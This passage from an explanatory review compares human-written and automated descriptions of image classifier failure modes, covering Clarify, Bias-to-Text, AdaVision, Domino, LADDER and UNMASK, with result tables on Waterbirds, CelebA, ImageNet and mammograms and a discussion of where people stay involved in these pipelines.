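The researchers' phrases picked out much harder images than the automated keywords did, and only the phrases led to a gain, although Lee and colleagues measured that gain on the same images they had used to come up with the phrases. Their examples of poor keywords include "street lamp", the top keyword for "spotlight", which fitted one image, and "goat", the top keyword for "bighorn". For "bighorn", the captioning model may have made the same sort of mistake as the classifier, so the keyword identifies a confusion but doesn't explain it.

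Still, the test favoured people. The researchers went through about 100 classes, and the test used only the 31 where they had found a phrase they considered worth keeping. A fair sample would include the classes where they found nothing. The researchers could also try several phrases and see the Error Score of each, while the pipeline was limited to one keyword chosen by a different score. That score can be highest for a word that fits only a few images, as the invented example shows.

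The number of matching phrases is even less informative, because it uses the researchers' phrase as the right answer. Bias-to-Text normally limits keywords to three words, so it was very unlikely to produce the five-word phrase "person holding a magnifying glass".

The published keyword lists, which cover six of the 31 classes, suggest that the pipeline did better than the 45.2% implies. In those six classes, 61 images had captions containing their class's top keyword, and the classifier got only 9 of them (15%) right. For "rifle", it was right on 2 of the 14 images captioned with "person". These accuracies are biased low because the keywords came from captions of mistakes, and the other 25 classes may have had poorer keywords. But part of the problem may have arisen later, when CLIP had to split a class by a word as broad as "person".

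Lee and colleagues could have run a better control using the keywords whose Error Scores they had used to choose the classes. Retraining with the highest-scoring keyword in each class would have shown what the person added to the same suggestions, but they don't report such a test.

### AdaVision's topics against Domino's captions

Gao and colleagues compared topics from AdaVision, their search tool, with descriptions from two versions of Domino. One version used the language model BERT to fill in sentence templates, and the other used the captioning model OFA. They compared five descriptions per method for each of six ImageNet classes. AdaVision's were the 30 topics from the repair test, and a researcher had supplied some of them.

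The researchers then searched LAION-5B for new pictures that matched each description, checked the first 50, and counted how often two classifiers failed on them. The table gives the average failure rates.

| Description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

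This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet comparison because the researchers tested every description on new pictures, excluding any pictures that AdaVision's users had already seen. The results in the ResNet-50 column are especially convincing. Domino analysed ResNet-50 separately, while AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14, yet the users' topics produced more than twice Domino's failure rate.

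The table also excludes the Domino descriptions that Gao and colleagues judged nonsensical or unrelated to the class, which were 61.6% of the BERT descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA descriptions. Some of the rest described the errors without identifying their cause. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures matching the description of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom.

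Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, but for ViT-H/14 that depends on the baseline. Domino's rates are below the 11.5% on ImageNet's own validation images, though that figure includes some reasonable answers marked as errors. The failure rate with Domino's descriptions was about six times as high as on ordinary photos of the same classes, judged by the same rules.

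Domino also had far fewer images to search. The six classes have 300 validation images in total, and at an error rate of 11.5% ViT-H/14 would misclassify about 34 of them, from which Domino had to produce 30 descriptions. AdaVision's users could search 5 billion images for up to 20 minutes per class and keep the five topics with the most failures. They also had GPT-3 to suggest topics, so the experiment compares people assisted by a language model with a clustering program. It is unknown how much of the difference comes from human judgement and how much from the larger pool of images.

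### What do automated descriptions achieve on the benchmarks?

Kim et al. and Ghosh et al. both retrained classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives their worst-group accuracies. The rows that mention true groups are for classifiers trained with real group labels.

| Source | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Group DRO, groups from Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 90.4% |
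| Kim and colleagues | Group DRO, true groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Standard training | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | DFR, true groups | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | LADDER, BLIP captions | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | LADDER, GPT-4o captions | 93.1% | 90.3% |

On both datasets, groups named by a program worked about as well as true group labels. Ghosh and colleagues put the language model's total cost at about $28. That covers only reading text, so the last row would cost more because GPT-4o also had to caption the images. Neither cost is likely to determine the choice between a pipeline and an annotator who needs 2.7 minutes.

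LADDER's gains were also large on medical images. On one set of mammograms, the classifier had been using calcium deposits as a shortcut for detecting abnormalities. For patients with abnormalities but no calcium deposits, standard training reached 45.6% accuracy, DFR 68.1% and LADDER 82.5%. Ghosh and colleagues used versions of CLIP trained on mammograms and chest X-rays, which could also be used with an annotator's phrases. Clarify's experiments used only ordinary CLIP.

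### Why the scores can't be compared directly with Clarify's

Clarify's average participant scored 69.8% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA, well below the automated pipelines. Several differences besides description quality contribute to this gap.

One difference is that Kim and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50, while Lee and colleagues trained one layer on top of an unchanged CLIP network. Even with true group labels, Group DRO reached only 81.3% on Waterbirds in Lee and colleagues' setting, compared with 89.9% in the table above, so even a perfect description would probably not have taken Clarify to 90%.

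We can roughly allow for this by comparing how much of the gap between standard training and Group DRO with true labels each method closed. On Waterbirds, Bias-to-Text closed all of it, the researchers' own phrases in Clarify about 69%, and the average participant's phrase about 36%. On CelebA, Bias-to-Text and the researchers' phrases closed all of it, and the average participant's phrase about 91%. By this measure, Bias-to-Text is ahead on Waterbirds and roughly level on CelebA. But it corrected both classes in each dataset, while each participant described only one.

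The pipelines also made more use of the validation set. Kim and colleagues tried eight combinations of training settings and used worst-group accuracy on images with true group labels to choose the best combination and decide when to stop training. Clarify's retraining has no comparable settings to tune, although its published averages are based on each participant's best phrase, which was chosen using group labels.

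The validation set may explain most of LADDER's result on Waterbirds, because LADDER fits its last layers on the balanced validation images. When LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar did the same without group labels or descriptions, they got 92.6%, slightly more than LADDER's 91.4%. On CelebA they got only 73.7%, so LADDER's hypotheses probably contributed about 15 points there.

Both benchmarks are also poor tests of discovery. Each has one strong shortcut, which people and programs describe in much the same words. Clarify's participants wrote "forest" and "men", and Bias-to-Text produced "forest" and "man". GPT-4o was also very likely trained on text about Waterbirds. Ghosh and colleagues kept words such as "water" and "background" out of their prompt, but GPT-4o may still recognise the benchmark from mentions of bird species, ducks in the ocean and bamboo forests.

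Lee and colleagues' comparison with RoboShot has similar problems, but here they favour Clarify. RoboShot, from 2023, uses a language model to rewrite the prompts CLIP uses to classify pictures, and it doesn't train on labelled images. With the larger CLIP network, ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 45.2% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA, compared with 81.8% and 88.8% for Clarify. On Waterbirds, standard training on the labelled images reaches 79.5% without any description, so almost all of Clarify's lead comes from the labels. On CelebA, RoboShot did much better without labels than class-balanced training did with them (63.7%).

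One experiment by Kim and colleagues compares human and automated descriptions more fairly. They added words about the setting to CLIP's class prompts, changing "a photo of a landbird" to "a photo of a landbird in the forest", for example, and left everything else unchanged. The words were either group names chosen by people, such as "water background", or keywords from Bias-to-Text.

| Words added to the prompt | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
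|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 76.2% |
| Group names chosen by people | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Keywords with positive scores | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Keywords with negative scores | 45.4% | 72.9% |

The program's keywords beat the human names by 8.0 and 3.3 points. But the people who chose the names were labelling groups they already knew about, not describing mistakes they had seen. The program also supplied more than a dozen phrases for Waterbirds, and averaging over many settings may help whether a person or a program writes the phrases. It would be fairer to compare the program's keywords with a list of all 26 participants' phrases.

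### Newer pipelines check their own hypotheses

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare their pipelines with older pipelines, not with people. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, compares its keywords with those of Domino and Bias-to-Text. It can also locate a fault inside the classifier, which a person looking at pictures can't do. In one test, a network identified two handwritten digits and then predicted their sum. For one group of pictures, it identified both 2s correctly but gave the sum as 5, so the fault was in the addition. For another group, it confidently misidentified a digit.

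Models that can describe images have started to replace separate captioning programs. Ghosh and colleagues tried LADDER with descriptions from one such model, LLaVA, and it did about as well on everyday photographs as with retrieved captions. On chest X-rays, descriptions from specialised models of the same type worked less well than real radiology reports. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also uses reports and patient records to explain the failures of medical classifiers.

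*GH-ESD* introduces a benchmark whose slices were defined by experts from real failures of systems that locate and outline objects. The benchmark can measure how often a pipeline finds those slices, but not whether the expert's description or the pipeline's would lead to a better repair.

Like Clarify, all of these methods start from a correlation between a feature and the mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also tests whether a classifier uses the feature. It works with text, where it is easier to remove one feature and leave the rest alone. Its main example is a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is linked to contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but a classifier trained on that data may not have learned to rely on it.

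UNMASK has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose suspicious patterns. Each pattern is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that have the pattern but for which that label is wrong.

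For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges whether the meaning has survived. The program then measures how far the edit changes the classifier's probability for the suspicious label y:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

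If the average drop in probability is large enough and statistically significant, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern. Of ten patterns found in the same training data, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on only six. A test based only on correlations in the data would have concluded that both models used all ten.

The same pieces of code supply group labels for DFR. On a collection of online comments, DFR with these labels matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy it reached with hand-made labels. On film reviews and similar texts, UNMASK found no pattern that the classifier used, and retraining on patterns that were merely correlated didn't help. That result matters for Clarify because it retrains on whatever phrase scores highest.

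An equivalent test for sliding doors would be to edit the cars out of the pictures and check whether the classifier is then correct. This is harder than deleting a word, because the edit may damage the door or leave traces that affect the classifier. But the test would work equally well for descriptions from people and from programs, and it would be a better way to compare them than the accuracy of a retrained model.

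### Where people remain inside the pipelines

Researchers do more of the work in these pipelines than the word "automated" suggests. In Bias-to-Text, they write the sentence templates for the keywords and decide how to group them. For CelebA, they used "man" and "male" for one group and an empty phrase for the other. "Man" only just passed the cut-off, with a score of 1.06. With OpenCLIP, a different version of CLIP, "player" would also have passed, at 1.30, and someone would have had to decide whether blond sports players were a group worth balancing.

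Kim and colleagues write that Bias-to-Text should help people find biases rather than fully automate the search, and that users should make the final judgement.

Ghosh and colleagues keep people out of the search because they worry that people would introduce their own biases. But domain experts, such as clinicians, check the hypotheses before the repair, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the checking subjective. Much of the medical knowledge in LADDER also comes from human writing. Its chest X-ray sentences come from radiologists' reports, and its mammogram sentences come from templates that a radiologist helped write.

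Someone also has to decide whether a difference in accuracy is a fault. A program can report that a classifier does worse on people with dark-blond hair, but it can't determine whether those people count as blond. Bias-to-Text can at least draw attention to such cases. For ImageNet's "fly" class, it returned the keyword "bee", which led Kim and colleagues to mislabeled pictures of bees.

### How programs can help annotators

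The evidence best supports having a program group the mistakes and a person describe them. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 73% of students' descriptions were correct when the students looked at Domino's clusters, compared with 35% when they looked at random errors. Domino's own captions did badly in Gao and colleagues' test, so its clusters seem more useful than its descriptions of them.

Programs can also supply ideas, as the suggested keywords did in Clarify's ImageNet search. Lee and colleagues recommend combining automated discovery more closely with human review. Even a poor suggestion can help, since a person might reject "goat" but look at the animals' surroundings because of it. But suggestions could also narrow what people look for, and nobody seems to have compared the phrases annotators write with and without suggestions.

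*VISLIX* (2025) lets a person inspect slices that a program has found, which may include failures the person would not have thought of. The person can also type a query to look for suspected failures that the program missed.

The second direction matters because a program's slice usually contains only part of what its name describes, as in the earlier example of giraffes near zebras. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) argues that discovery programs look for areas of poor performance without checking that they have found every example of a concept. The paper therefore treats automated discovery as a source of hypotheses and presents its own tool, SemSlicer, to test them by collecting all the examples that fit a written criterion. The same test works for phrases people write.
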